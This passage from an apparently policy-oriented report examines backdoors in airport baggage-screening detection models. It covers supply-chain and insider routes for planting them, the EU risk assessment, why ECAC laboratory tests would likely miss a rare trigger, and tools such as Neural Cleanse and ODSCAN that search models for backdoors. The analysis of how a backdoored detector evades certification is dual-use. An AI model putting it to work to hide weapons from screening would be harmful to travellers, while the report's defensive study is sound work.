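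Pretrained weights give outsiders a better chance of planting a backdoor. Developers of image software often start with a model that someone else trained on a huge number of photographs, then continue training it on their own images. Large public datasets are often spread over many servers, and Reese and colleagues warn that an outsider who gains control of one server could change what later users download.

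An attacker can also publish a tampered model. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor in pretrained weights that stays dormant until a user has adapted the model to a new task, and then activates only when the trigger is present. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, most of the tampered models passed as clean when researchers ran six published defences on them.

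That attack relies on prompt learning, in which the user trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A baggage developer is more likely to retrain the weights. Retraining might remove a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues note that the first backdoors in image classifiers could survive when developers adapted the model to a new task.

The attacker's main difficulty is not knowing which company, if any, will build baggage software from the general-purpose weights they publish. If a developer uses a tampered model, comparing the file with the published original won't reveal the backdoor, because the original contains it too. The developer would have to search the model itself for the backdoor.

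An outside company that develops the detection algorithm may control the data, the training procedure and the finished weights. The one reliable disappearance attack in Dunnett and colleagues' account required this access. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies a similar situation in medicine, where a user sends clean, labelled images to a service provider and gets back a tampered component that changes the model's answers without changing its weights. Tests on clean data don't reveal the backdoor, and checking that the original weights are intact wouldn't either. A scanner manufacturer testing an algorithm it had bought would face the same problem.

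A company has strong reasons not to plant a backdoor, because discovery could end its business. One employee acting alone is more plausible. Reese and colleagues point out that insiders already have passwords and know how the systems work, although most of the AI cases they list involve theft of code or trade secrets. The closest to sabotage is a report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, interfered with model training by changing code, but few details are public.

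An outsider who breaks into the training systems could do as much as an employee. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to customers' private models or related files. The developer's other staff are the people most likely to notice such tampering, provided the company records every change to data and code and has a second person approve it.

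Remote maintenance and updates give an attacker an opportunity after the software has passed its tests. Someone who can install an update may be able to replace the model without tampering with the training data. The attacker would need the supplier's login details, control of its update system or physical access to the scanner. The airport is well placed to notice, because it can record each connection and compare the installed file with the approved one. That comparison detects a file swapped on site, but not a backdoor that was already in the approved version.

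### The EU's assessment of detection equipment

Maintenance ranks near the top of the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment Detection Equipment* (2026). The group brings together EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The assessment is dated 30 January 2026, and the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) announced its publication on 13 February.

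It covers detection equipment at borders, ports and airports that uses software or connects to computer networks. Examples include X-ray and CT scanners, radiation detectors and number-plate readers. It expressly includes explosive detection systems for cabin baggage combined with APIDS.

National experts identified 13 risks and ranked them by multiplying likelihood by impact. The table keeps their order. The last column is this report's interpretation of how each risk relates to the detection model.

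| Rank | Risk | Could it help someone alter the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on one or a few manufacturers | Indirectly: one compromised supplier reaches many sites |
| 2 | Authorised access for installation and maintenance | Yes |
| 3 | Malware | Yes |
| 4 | Technical failures, including faulty updates | No, though a faulty update could also cause misses |
| 5 | Unauthorised digital access through the equipment | Yes |
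| 6 | Surveillance of systems and premises | Indirectly: it could reveal how staff protect the equipment |
| 7 | Unauthorised physical access | Yes |
| 8 | Missing access controls | Yes |
| 9 | Damage from weather and other natural events | No |
| 10 | Attacks that make equipment unavailable | No |
| 11 | Many hardware and software versions in use | Indirectly: it is harder to know which model is running |
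| 12 | Failures in a connected network | No |
| 13 | Mistakes by untrained staff | No |

The experts did not assess backdoors in machine-learning models. They use "back door" for a hidden way into a computer system, and they leave risks from AI to a possible separate study. The ranking therefore doesn't estimate how likely a backdoored detector is, but it shows how easily someone might get close enough to a detector to replace it.

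The NIS Cooperation Group reports that remote maintenance is general practice, with few exceptions. At least one member state keeps no access records, and only a limited number have their own officials supervise the work. All the experts nevertheless considered that maintenance follows the "4-eye principle", under which a second person checks the first person's work. This is hard to reconcile with the group's conclusion that many customs administrations allow suppliers unsupervised remote access. Perhaps the second person often works for the supplier, in which case the check offers little protection against a compromised supplier.

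The experts rated most of the 13 risks as unlikely, partly because most customs authorities still don't connect their scanners to larger networks. Larger airports have already connected theirs to manage settings and maintenance centrally, so the low rating is less reassuring for them. The experts also struggled to find objective evidence of whether the risks had ever materialised. One member state said it was hard to guard against back doors because the equipment works as a "black box".

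The group makes seven recommendations, all non-binding:

1. Strengthen the cybersecurity of detection equipment generally.
2. Tighten security around maintenance, repairs and upgrades.
3. Agree on common EU security protocols.
4. Apply the EU's supply-chain measures, including those for high-risk suppliers.
5. Share information about threats.
6. Write security requirements into public tenders and buy jointly more often.
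7. Develop more screening technology within the EU.

The fourth recommendation refers to the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026), a shared but voluntary method for assessing and reducing supply-chain risks, which is meant to complement a proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act. The group calls the recommendations relatively generic. The second is the most useful against tampering after approval, because it would apply to everyone who can install software. None of the seven includes testing a detection model for a backdoor, which is unsurprising because AI was outside the scope.

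### Nuctech and the question of trust in suppliers

Much of the European debate about scanner suppliers concerns Nuctech, a Chinese manufacturer that belongs to a state-controlled group. Critics fear that the Chinese government could use the company to obtain sensitive data from borders and airports, or to make its equipment miss items. Nuctech denies that its equipment is a security risk and says the data belongs to its customers.

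Nobody has published proof that Nuctech tampered with a scanner or its software. The European Commission opened an investigation into the company in December 2025. That investigation concerns foreign subsidies and whether they distort competition, so a finding against Nuctech would not be evidence of tampering.

The NIS Cooperation Group describes disputes involving Nuctech without naming the company. Lithuania blocked Nuctech's scanning equipment on national security grounds, after an intelligence agency warned about foreign investment and political influence. The detailed reasons are secret. In 2022 several members of the European Parliament challenged a contract for scanners at Strasbourg Airport.

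The group gives more of the reasoning behind a Belgian decision. The finance ministry excluded a company with ties to a foreign government from a tender for customs scanners after the national security agency warned about depending on a powerful country that used economic deals for political ends. Belgian customs already owned equipment from the same company, but those machines were not connected to one another or to a central system. The new ones would have been networked, which the authorities considered a much greater risk.

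A government can reasonably refuse a supplier on such grounds without proof of sabotage, because it is judging what the supplier might later do under pressure. The secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how strong the evidence is and leaves the company with few specific claims to answer.

In a market this small, excluding one supplier also increases dependence on the companies that remain, and the group ranks dependence on a few manufacturers as the greatest of its 13 risks. The remaining companies' models need checking too, because a dishonest employee or a tampered set of pretrained weights could affect a European or American product just as easily.

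### How much priority the threat deserves

The main argument for giving backdoors low priority is that an attacker would have to get so much right. They need access to the model, possibly years before the attack, and then somebody must carry the right bag through the right checkpoint. In the meantime, the developer may retrain the model or the airport may change supplier. Rehearsing is also difficult, because every trial at a real checkpoint risks a random alarm and a search. Someone who wants to harm aviation has simpler options, and the European Commission's aviation security review, *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026), singles out insiders as a particular concern.

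A successful backdoor would also gain the attacker less than it may seem. A backdoor in the prohibited-items software would not normally disable the explosives algorithm, and aircraft have other protections, such as locked cockpit doors. Planting a backdoor looks like a poor use of an attacker's time for a single attack on one flight.

A backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants access to many airports over a long period, such as a hostile state. A corrupt screener can help only in one lane during a shift. Frankfurt alone has the same detection software on more than 50 scanners, and a backdoor in a shared model could be present in all of them. The person who plants it doesn't have to travel, because others can carry the bags.

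A problem at one aviation supplier can affect several airports at once. In 2025 an attack on MUSE, a passenger-handling system from Collins Aerospace, affected several major European airports. According to the European Commission, staff had to process passengers manually, which led to long queues, delays and cancellations. That disruption made the attack obvious, but a backdoored detector could reach as many airports without causing any queues.

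Whether a person still views every image matters more than any of these. The attacker's work is the same either way, but the result is far more dependable at an airport where screeners view only the images that trigger an alarm, even if some alarms are random.

An airport whose screeners view every image can therefore reasonably put other security problems first. An airport that plans to stop having screeners view every image should first ask who trained the model, what they started from and who can replace it, because after the change far fewer people will be looking at the images who might notice a weapon the software has missed.

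## Why can a backdoored model pass certification?

European approval rests on laboratory tests of how well screening software finds prohibited items, so an airport may buy approved software that nobody has checked for tampering. A backdoored model can do well in those tests because it behaves normally until the trigger appears.

### How Europe tests screening software

European governments test security equipment together through the Common Evaluation Process (CEP), a laboratory programme of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). In February 2023 the programme's management group assigned APIDS testing to five laboratories, two in Germany and one each in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to ECAC's *CEP implements testing of APIDS and EVD* (2023).

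ECAC (2025) explains the procedure in its answers to frequently asked questions. A manufacturer applies, and the management group chooses a laboratory, rotating between them to keep the process impartial. The manufacturer's staff then teach the laboratory to operate the system, but they may not be present during the test. A full test generally has three phases:

1. **Scoping test.** The laboratory runs a small version of the main test to see whether the system is likely to pass. If it falls short, the manufacturer may make one attempt to improve it.
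2. **Detailed statistical test.** The laboratory measures whether the system reaches the required standard.
3. **Exploratory test.** The laboratory measures other things that could matter at an airport but don't count towards the standard.

For explosive detection systems, the laboratory measures the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. ECAC's public documents don't list the measurements for APIDS, but a useful standard would need both, because software could otherwise pass by raising an alarm on every bag.

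When a manufacturer changes only the detection software, the laboratory can run the new algorithm on scans it stored during an earlier full test of identical hardware, without packing or scanning any new bags. ECAC calls this a simulator re-test.

After a successful test, ECAC sends the results to its 44 member states and the European Commission. Each state decides whether to approve the product. The manufacturer receives a letter stating whether the equipment met the standard. ECAC issues no certificate, although vendors often describe a pass as ECAC certification, as SeeTrue (2026) did in January.

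A pass also makes the product eligible for the "EU Stamp", a marking that allows airports across the EU to install it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020) allows airports to use the product while the final stamp is pending. The European Commission bases the stamp on the laboratory's reports, and the regulation does not require anyone to examine the training data or the model's weights first.

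National authorities can add their own requirements. In October 2024, Smiths Detection reported that a Dutch laboratory had tested its software against APIDS Standard 1 and against additional Dutch requirements, which also concerned detection.

Many countries therefore depend on the same few laboratories. Britain still follows ECAC's results, although it is outside the EU. The Department for Transport has repeatedly updated *Explosive detection systems (EDS) for aviation security* (2013), its list of approved scanners for hold baggage and cargo, to match them, most recently in September 2026. If a laboratory misses a backdoor, the other authorities probably will too, because they are reading the same test results.

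### What outsiders can see

ECAC publishes the general procedure and the configurations that pass. The performance requirements and detailed test methods are confidential, although manufacturers can ask their national authority for the requirements. A buyer can't look up which weapons the laboratory used, how many it scanned or what share the software had to find. A buyer also can't see how many attempts a product needed, because the public list contains only configurations that passed.

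Even the manufacturer learns little about the test. The laboratory explains the provisional results only orally and uses codes instead of threat names.

This secrecy helps stop suppliers from training their software to recognise the test weapons and little else. It also helps stop terrorists from using the detection rates to choose a weapon the software often misses. But it does little against a backdoor, because the person planting it doesn't need to know what is in the test bags. They only need the model to work well on ordinary bags, which an honest developer also wants.

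It seems unlikely that the laboratories look for backdoors under a confidential requirement, since ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes the aim as evaluating technical performance. Such a search would fit naturally in the exploratory phase. ECAC publishes the extra measurements for seven kinds of equipment, but not for APIDS.

### The July 2026 list

ECAC (2026) last updated its public APIDS list on 28 July. The list has two entries, both at Standard 1:

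| | SeeTrue | Smiths Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX and 6040 CTiX Model S |
| Detection algorithm | SeeTrue APIDS 41.11.0 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |
| Trays | Three part numbers | Six part numbers |
| Operating concept | APIDS Test ConOps V1.1, January 2023 | Document 95596016 |
| Dates in 2026 | 7 January; correction on 6 February | 10 April; configuration change on 20 May; update on 28 July |

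The algorithm versions are the most useful detail for a buyer worried about tampering, because a result is valid only for the listed configuration. A pass for version 41.11.0 does not cover version 41.12. Smiths Detection's entry lists two versions, and a backdoor could be in one and not the other, so a buyer should ask which one it will receive.

The manufacturer supplies the version number, so a tampered model could carry the same number as the model that passed. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, would give stronger evidence because changing even one weight would change the code. ECAC's list contains no hashes, so an airport can't use it to confirm that its scanner is running the file the laboratory tested.

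SeeTrue's algorithm runs on scanners that other companies make. ECAC notes that the scanner's manufacturer consented to and supported the evaluation, but this doesn't mean that the manufacturer inspected the model. A buyer would have to ask SeeTrue about the training data and weights, and ask the scanner manufacturer who can install or replace the software. SeeTrue says its software processes images on the airport's premises, but the model still comes from outside the airport.

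The trays are on the list because they appear in the scans and could affect detection. They matter more for ordinary performance than for tampering. If an airport uses a different tray, the laboratory's detection rate may not apply there.

The operating concept is the manufacturer's description of how staff should use the equipment. It should show which images a screener has to view, and therefore how much the screening relies on the model. The public list gives only the document's name or number, so a buyer needs to obtain the document. SeeTrue says its approved algorithm allows screeners to view only the images that trigger an alarm.

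ECAC doesn't fully explain the configuration change of 20 May. Its management group endorsed the change as not affecting detection. Such changes typically include new computer hardware, new interfaces and software features outside the detection algorithm. ECAC (2026) listed only the 6040 CTiX as the scanner in Smiths Detection's April entry. The Model S appeared later, but the list doesn't show whether adding it was the May change.

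The endorsement covers the declared change and its effect on ordinary detection, so it does not rule out that someone altered the model at the same time. A buyer should ask what changed and whether the model file stayed identical. The February correction to SeeTrue's entry is less important, since ECAC uses such corrections mainly for typing errors in the names of parts.

### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

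Suppose a pattern resembling the trigger occurs by accident in 1 bag in 100,000, and a laboratory tests the software on 2,000 bags. These numbers are only an illustration, because the size of the real test is confidential. The chance that at least one bag contains the pattern is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. The laboratory would need around 300,000 bags for a 95 per cent chance:

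| Bags in the test | Chance that at least one contains the pattern |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A backdoor that hides weapons has no visible effect unless the bag also contains a weapon. If half of the 2,000 bags contain one, the chance of seeing the backdoor take effect falls to about 1 per cent.

Even if a test bag triggered the backdoor and the software missed the weapon, the laboratory would probably take it for an ordinary miss. Software that finds 90 per cent of 1,000 weapons misses about 100 of them, and chance alone could easily make that 90 or 110.

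Simulator re-tests don't improve these odds, because the laboratory runs each new version on the same stored scans. After ten versions, the chance of including the pattern is still 2 per cent, whereas ten tests with fresh sets of 2,000 bags would raise it to 18 per cent. Stored scans do let the laboratory compare the old and new versions bag by bag, so someone can investigate if an update misses a weapon that the previous version found easily.

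Years of normal use might not reveal the backdoor either. If the pattern occurs in 1 bag in 100,000 and is unrelated to guns, at the 2022 rate of about 6,500 firearms a year, a gun and the pattern would appear together about once in 15 years across all American checkpoints. Even then, somebody would have to find the gun and realise the software had missed it.

### What 300 successes prove

A system can pass a test without any failures and still have a small failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the software finds every weapon in 300 trials, the laboratory can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

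Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no cases doesn't prove that a treatment never causes the effect. Readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

The bound holds only for bags like those in the sample. Backdoored software could find every weapon in ordinary bags but miss every weapon when the trigger is present. If the trigger occurs in 1 bag in 100,000, the overall miss rate is 0.001 per cent, far below the 1 per cent bound. The laboratory's statement would be correct, but an attacker would include the trigger deliberately, and the miss rate for bags containing it is 100 per cent.

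Testing more ordinary bags would lower the bound but wouldn't solve this problem. A laboratory that already knew the trigger could expose the backdoor with a few bags.

### What a pass is worth

A pass shows that a particular configuration met a detection standard under laboratory conditions. Because the laboratory chose the threats and ran the test without the manufacturer present, a pass is much better evidence than a vendor's own trial. Software that passes is unlikely to be generally poor at finding the kinds of weapon tested.

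The test could also catch a badly made backdoor. Some backdoors make the software less accurate even on bags without the trigger, so it might fail the test. Others might have a trigger that is common in luggage. If the trigger appeared in 1 bag in 20, a test with 1,000 weapons would include about 50 in bags with the trigger. Software that normally finds 90 per cent of weapons would then miss about 45 more than expected, which could be enough to fail the test.

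Results have no expiry date, so a product stays on ECAC's list until the standard it met becomes obsolete. The Commission can suspend the EU Stamp if it learns that equipment does not meet its standard, but a model with a proven backdoor might still meet it by finding enough weapons in ordinary bags. It is not publicly known whether the confidential requirements address this.

### Testing the screener with projected threats

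Airports continue testing after they install the equipment, often with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored X-ray images of threats into a screener's normal work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) allows the system to add a weapon to the image of a passenger's real bag or to show a stored image of a whole bag with a weapon inside. Afterwards, the system shows the screener whether the threat was a projection and records the screener's response.

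Without threat image projection (TIP), screeners would get little practice or feedback, because real weapons are so rare. TIP also produces a hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener reports. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) gives an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

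The hit rate can make screeners look better than they are if the projections are easy to recognise. In the same study, 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images from conventional X-ray machines. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 34 per cent of the airport's projections contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of projections onto loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those onto bags.

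TIP adds the threat before the image reaches the screener, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) explain, but this may be too late to test the detection software. Suppose the model analyses a harmless bag and raises no alarm, and TIP then adds a gun to the image. The screener sees the gun and scores a hit, but the model never received an image containing a gun. The score would be the same even if the model had a backdoor or had not been running.

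TIP had the same purpose on older equipment with automatic detection. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration on the CTX 5000, a CT scanner that searched checked baggage for explosives. Screeners had to learn to tell real threats from harmless bags that had set off the alarm.

An airport could test the model as well if its system inserted the threat image before the software analysed the scan. Akcay and Breckon report that researchers already use projected threats to train detection models. But the model might miss a projected threat only because the image was unrealistic. The test would also still be unlikely to include the trigger.

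### Testing the whole checkpoint

In a covert test, an auditor takes a concealed test item through the checkpoint without warning the staff. ECAC trains national auditors to design and carry out such tests (ECAC, 2022). A covert test is more complete than threat image projection (TIP) because the item physically passes through the scanner, so the installed model has to analyse it.

The number of trials is still too small to catch a rare trigger. Suppose auditors run 300 covert tests in a year and the checkpoint finds every item. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the checkpoint's failure rate for the kinds of bag the auditors packed. But if the trigger occurs in 1 bag in 100,000, the chance that any of the 300 bags contained it is only 0.3 per cent.

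A covert test also measures the software, the screener and any bag search together. If the test item gets through, the model may have missed it, or a screener may have dismissed a correct alarm. If staff find the item, the model may still have missed it, because a screener who views every image can spot a knife that the model didn't mark. Auditors can judge the model only if they record whether it raised an alarm for the item.

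## How can a finished model be searched for a backdoor?

A laboratory test with ordinary bags can reveal a backdoor only if one of the bags happens to contain the trigger. Researchers have therefore built tools that examine the model itself, before anyone puts it into use, and look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. (Other defences check or clean each image while the model is running.)

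Most of these tools use one of three methods. Trigger inversion is a search, by optimisation, for a small pattern that would make the model misbehave. Weight analysis looks for unusual features in the model's internal numbers. Output statistics compare the model's answers to ordinary images with the answers an honest model would give. The methods need different things from the supplier:

| Method | Access to the model | Data |
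|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | The weights | A few clean, labelled images of each class |
| Weight analysis | The weights, but no need to run the model | Many similar models, already known to be clean or backdoored |
| Output statistics | Usually the scores of all candidate boxes | Clean images, and often the number of training examples in each class |

A tester who can read a model's weights has white-box access. With black-box access, the tester can only give the model images and see its output. An airport with a finished scanner may have even less access, because it can send bags through the machine but may be unable to give the software an image file.

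### Trigger inversion in a simple classifier

A clean model will classify every picture as an umbrella only if each picture is changed a lot. If the model has a backdoor that produces the answer "umbrella", adding the trigger is enough, and triggers are usually small. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to test image classifiers for backdoors. Newer tools work better, but many still use much the same optimisation.

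The tester takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that class as its answer to almost every image. As before, the pattern consists of a mask m and colours Δ, which change an image x into x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. For class t, the tool looks for the m and Δ that minimise

average of ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

The average runs over the clean images, and the loss ℓ is small when the model outputs t. The size |m| is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. λ (lambda) sets how much the size counts. If λ is 0.01, a 400-pixel pattern with a loss of 0.01 has a total of 4.01, while a 20-pixel pattern with a loss of 0.05 has a total of 0.25, so the search selects the smaller pattern. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still makes the model output t on more than 99 per cent of the images.

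This search changes the pattern and keeps the weights fixed, unlike training, which changes the weights. At each step, the tool calculates how a slight change in each value of m and Δ would affect the total, moves all the values in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. The tool needs access to the weights to calculate these effects efficiently.

The tester now has one pattern size for each class and has to decide whether any is suspiciously small. In an invented example, a classifier has seven classes, and the patterns cover 22, 88, 94, 96, 99, 102 and 110 pixels. The median is 96. The distances from the median are 74, 8, 2, 0, 3, 6 and 14, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 6. Neural Cleanse then calculates an anomaly index for each class:

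anomaly index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The 22-pixel pattern has an index of about 8.3, and the 110-pixel pattern has one of about 1.6. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median, so here it flags only the class with the 22-pixel pattern.

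In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The tool was less precise at identifying the affected class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right one and 23 others. That search took 5.2 hours, at about 15 seconds per class, but dropping unpromising classes early reduced the time to 1.3 hours.

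The search doesn't always recover the attacker's own trigger. In two of the six models, the recovered pattern was in a different part of the image from the original and less than a fifth of its size, but it activated the same backdoor. A tester therefore shouldn't dismiss a pattern because it looks like meaningless specks.

### Patterns that nobody planted

The tester has to limit the size of the patterns the tool considers, because a pattern that covers most of a picture will change any model's answer and cause a false alarm. If the limit is too low, however, the tool can miss a large trigger.

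*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found that even a small pattern can act like a backdoor trigger in a clean model. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels that resembled the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, made one model mistake 78 per cent of hummingbird pictures for juncos. When allowed patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, a widely used search tool wrongly flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models as backdoored.

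The tool EX-RAY compares the features in the recovered pattern with those that normally separate the two classes. If they largely match, the pattern is probably natural. This check removed 78 to 100 per cent of the false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30 per cent. False alarms from natural patterns also seem likely with baggage. If a pattern that looks like a pair of finger loops makes a model report a knife as scissors, the model has probably just learned what scissors look like.

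A search also has to assume something about how the trigger changes the image. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that an inversion method that works against one kind of backdoor may fail against another. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) attributes such failures to assumptions about the trigger's form that don't hold for every attack. Its tool searches for the type of change as well as the pattern. According to Reese and colleagues, the patterns it recovered worked on average 95.6 per cent of the time across eight attack methods, but these tests were on image classifiers.

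### Why detectors are harder to search

A classifier gives one answer per image, so the tester only has to try each possible answer as the backdoor's target. An object detector can also miss an object, put it in the wrong place or report one that isn't there, and a backdoor may affect one object in an image without affecting the others.

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a trigger-inversion tool for detectors and explains how large the search could become. An image of 300 by 300 pixels contains about 2 billion possible boxes. A complete search would try every combination of target class, place to put the pattern, and box the backdoor might produce. With ten classes, that makes 10 × (2 billion)², or about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations, not counting differences in the pattern's appearance.

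The search can cover object disappearance because detectors have an internal label for "no object", usually called background. Most candidate boxes get this label and never appear on the screen. To hide a knife, a trigger has to change the boxes around the knife from "knife" to "background", so the tool can treat disappearance as a misclassification with background as the target. It can treat a moved box as two misclassifications, in which the correct box becomes "background" and a nearby background box becomes "knife".

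The Neural Cleanse outlier test doesn't transfer easily to backdoors that make objects disappear. It compares target classes with one another, but here the only target is background. A tester could instead compare the weapon classes, checking whether hiding knives takes a much smaller pattern than hiding guns. That might expose a backdoor limited to knives. A backdoor that hides everything would make every class easy to hide, so none would stand out.

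The last steps of detection, the confidence threshold and the removal of duplicates, cause a different problem. They either keep a box or delete it, so a slight change to the pattern usually doesn't affect the final boxes or show whether the search is getting closer. ODSCAN uses the candidate boxes from before these steps, where a slight change to the pattern also changes the scores slightly.

*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents another inversion tool for detectors and criticises the assumption that a trigger affects every test example equally. If the trigger affects some examples much less than others, a search that weights them all equally may settle on a poor pattern.

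### How ODSCAN narrows the search

ODSCAN needs the weights and usually about 20 clean images of each class. It reduces the work in five steps:

1. **Pick likely pairs of classes.** The tool puts random patches on or near objects and records which wrong classes gain the highest scores. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs, such as "knife to background". This works because a backdoored model needs only a small trigger to get from one class to the other, so even a random patch may push it part of the way.
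2. **Stay near the object.** A distant trigger rarely has a reliable effect, so the tool tries patterns only around the object.
3. **Concentrate on the boxes that respond.** At first the tool tries to change all the relevant boxes. After a short warm-up, it weights each box by its current score for the target class. A box with a score of 0.3 then counts 300 times as much as one with a score of 0.001, so thousands of unaffected boxes no longer drown out the few that matter.
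4. **Keep the pattern compact.** The tool restricts the pattern to simple outlines, which prevents the search from scattering changes all over the image.
5. **Check the result.** The tool flags the model only if the pattern works on at least 60 per cent of the images and the model gives the wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. Clean detectors also have patches that work more than half the time, but usually with lower confidence.

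An airport worried mainly about missed weapons might not need the first step. Software with eight weapon classes has nine labels, counting background, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 ways to change one label to another. Only eight of these change a weapon to background, and a tester could search all eight.

In its developers' tests on models from TrojAI, ODSCAN found 95 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse, adapted for detectors, found 35 per cent and wrongly flagged 20 per cent. ODSCAN needed about seven minutes per model, whereas several older inversion tools averaged 50 hours. In the harder of TrojAI's two object-detection rounds, ODSCAN reached an AUROC of 0.926 for telling backdoored models from clean ones, compared with 0.763 for the next-best entry.

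In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues, who built a competing tool called DistScan, tested ODSCAN on backdoors that affect the whole scene. They used 12 groups of models, each half clean and half backdoored. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50 per cent in every group. Running the search for 100 rounds instead of 30 didn't help.

Wang and colleagues attribute this failure partly to ODSCAN's focus on triggers that turn one particular class into another. This explanation fits backdoors that hide every object or fill the image with false ones well. It is less convincing for backdoors that give every object the same wrong class, because Cheng and colleagues had also tested ODSCAN on that type and found it 95 to 100 per cent accurate.

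The choice of triggers may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues say that ODSCAN assumes a simpler patch than attackers need to use. Cheng and colleagues recovered some patterns that were more complicated, but in that experiment they told the tool which class was the target. The two teams also used different images. ODSCAN seems to work well when a backdoor resembles those its developers expected, but a buyer can't know whether it does.

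### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis examines a network's weights, so it doesn't need any images. TrojAI teams reduced each layer of a network to summary figures, such as its largest, smallest and average weight. They then trained a second, simpler model on the figures from many clean and backdoored networks to classify a new network as clean or backdoored.

The figures must not depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves the weights but doesn't change the model's answers. The average of the layer's weights stays the same after the swap, but the value at row 5, column 9 may change. Some tools sort the weights first. Others use singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions and don't change when neurons are reordered.

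The second model must be trained on many examples. For the harder object-detection round, TrojAI supplied 185 models, of which 96 were clean and 89 had one of four kinds of backdoor. No backdoored baggage detectors have been published, so a laboratory would have to train its own collection, ideally with the same design as the product, similar bag images, and backdoors like the one it is trying to find. A developer might be able to do this, but an airport almost certainly couldn't.

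Searching a finished model for a backdoor is easier when the developer started from published weights, because the tester can subtract those weights from the finished ones and examine only what changed. This method would miss a backdoor in the published weights themselves.

Large models are harder to check because a backdoor can spread over more weights. Suppose that a backdoor has to lower a knife's z by 6, as in the earlier example, and that n weights share the work equally. If the trigger gives each of them an input of 1, each weight has to change by 6/n. Suppose also that a weight normally varies by about 0.05 from one honestly trained model to another. The average of n independent weights then varies by 0.05/√n:

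| Weights that share the work | Change in each weight, and so in their average | Normal variation of the average | Change divided by normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 1.2 |

With 100 weights, the average is far outside its normal range, but with 10,000, an equally strong backdoor shifts it by hardly more than chance variation. A real tester would do worse, because the calculation assumes that they know which weights to average. The detectors in that TrojAI round had 35 million weights or more.

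Larger models also produce more summary figures, so the second model needs more examples to learn which ones matter. Reese and colleagues add that a backdoor is harder to find when a simple task leaves much of a network's capacity unused. This could apply to baggage software that uses a large general-purpose network to recognize a handful of classes, although cluttered bags make the task harder than the number of classes suggests.

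The results fit this explanation. Weight analysis reached an AUROC of 0.99 on some of TrojAI's other tasks, such as malware detection, but only 0.75 in the harder object-detection round, where trigger inversion reached 0.93. Cheng and colleagues give a lower figure, 0.694, as the best result for weight analysis in that round. For a baggage detector, weight analysis is better suited to a quick first check than to deciding whether to accept the model.

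### Comparing the model's answers with its training data

DistScan needs neither the trigger nor the weights. It relies on the finding that poisoning can change the mix of classes among a detector's candidate boxes, even on clean images. The tool compares that mix with the mix in the training data:

1. **Get the training counts.** The tester obtains the number of labelled objects of each class in the training data and converts the numbers into shares.
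2. **Choose clean images.** Some detectors, such as YOLO, find and classify objects in a single stage, and for these the tester uses whole images. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them. For these the tester uses cropped pictures of single objects, ten for each class.
3. **Collect the candidate boxes.** The tester runs the model and records every candidate box, with its class and score, before the software removes duplicates.
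4. **Drop the weakest boxes.** The tool discards those with a score below 0.0005.
5. **Count the rest.** It adds up the remaining boxes of each class over all the images and converts the totals into shares.
6. **Measure the difference.** It calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares.
7. **Compare with a limit.** If the divergence is above the limit, the tool flags the model.

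The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. If the training shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the model's shares are q₁, q₂ and so on, and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, then

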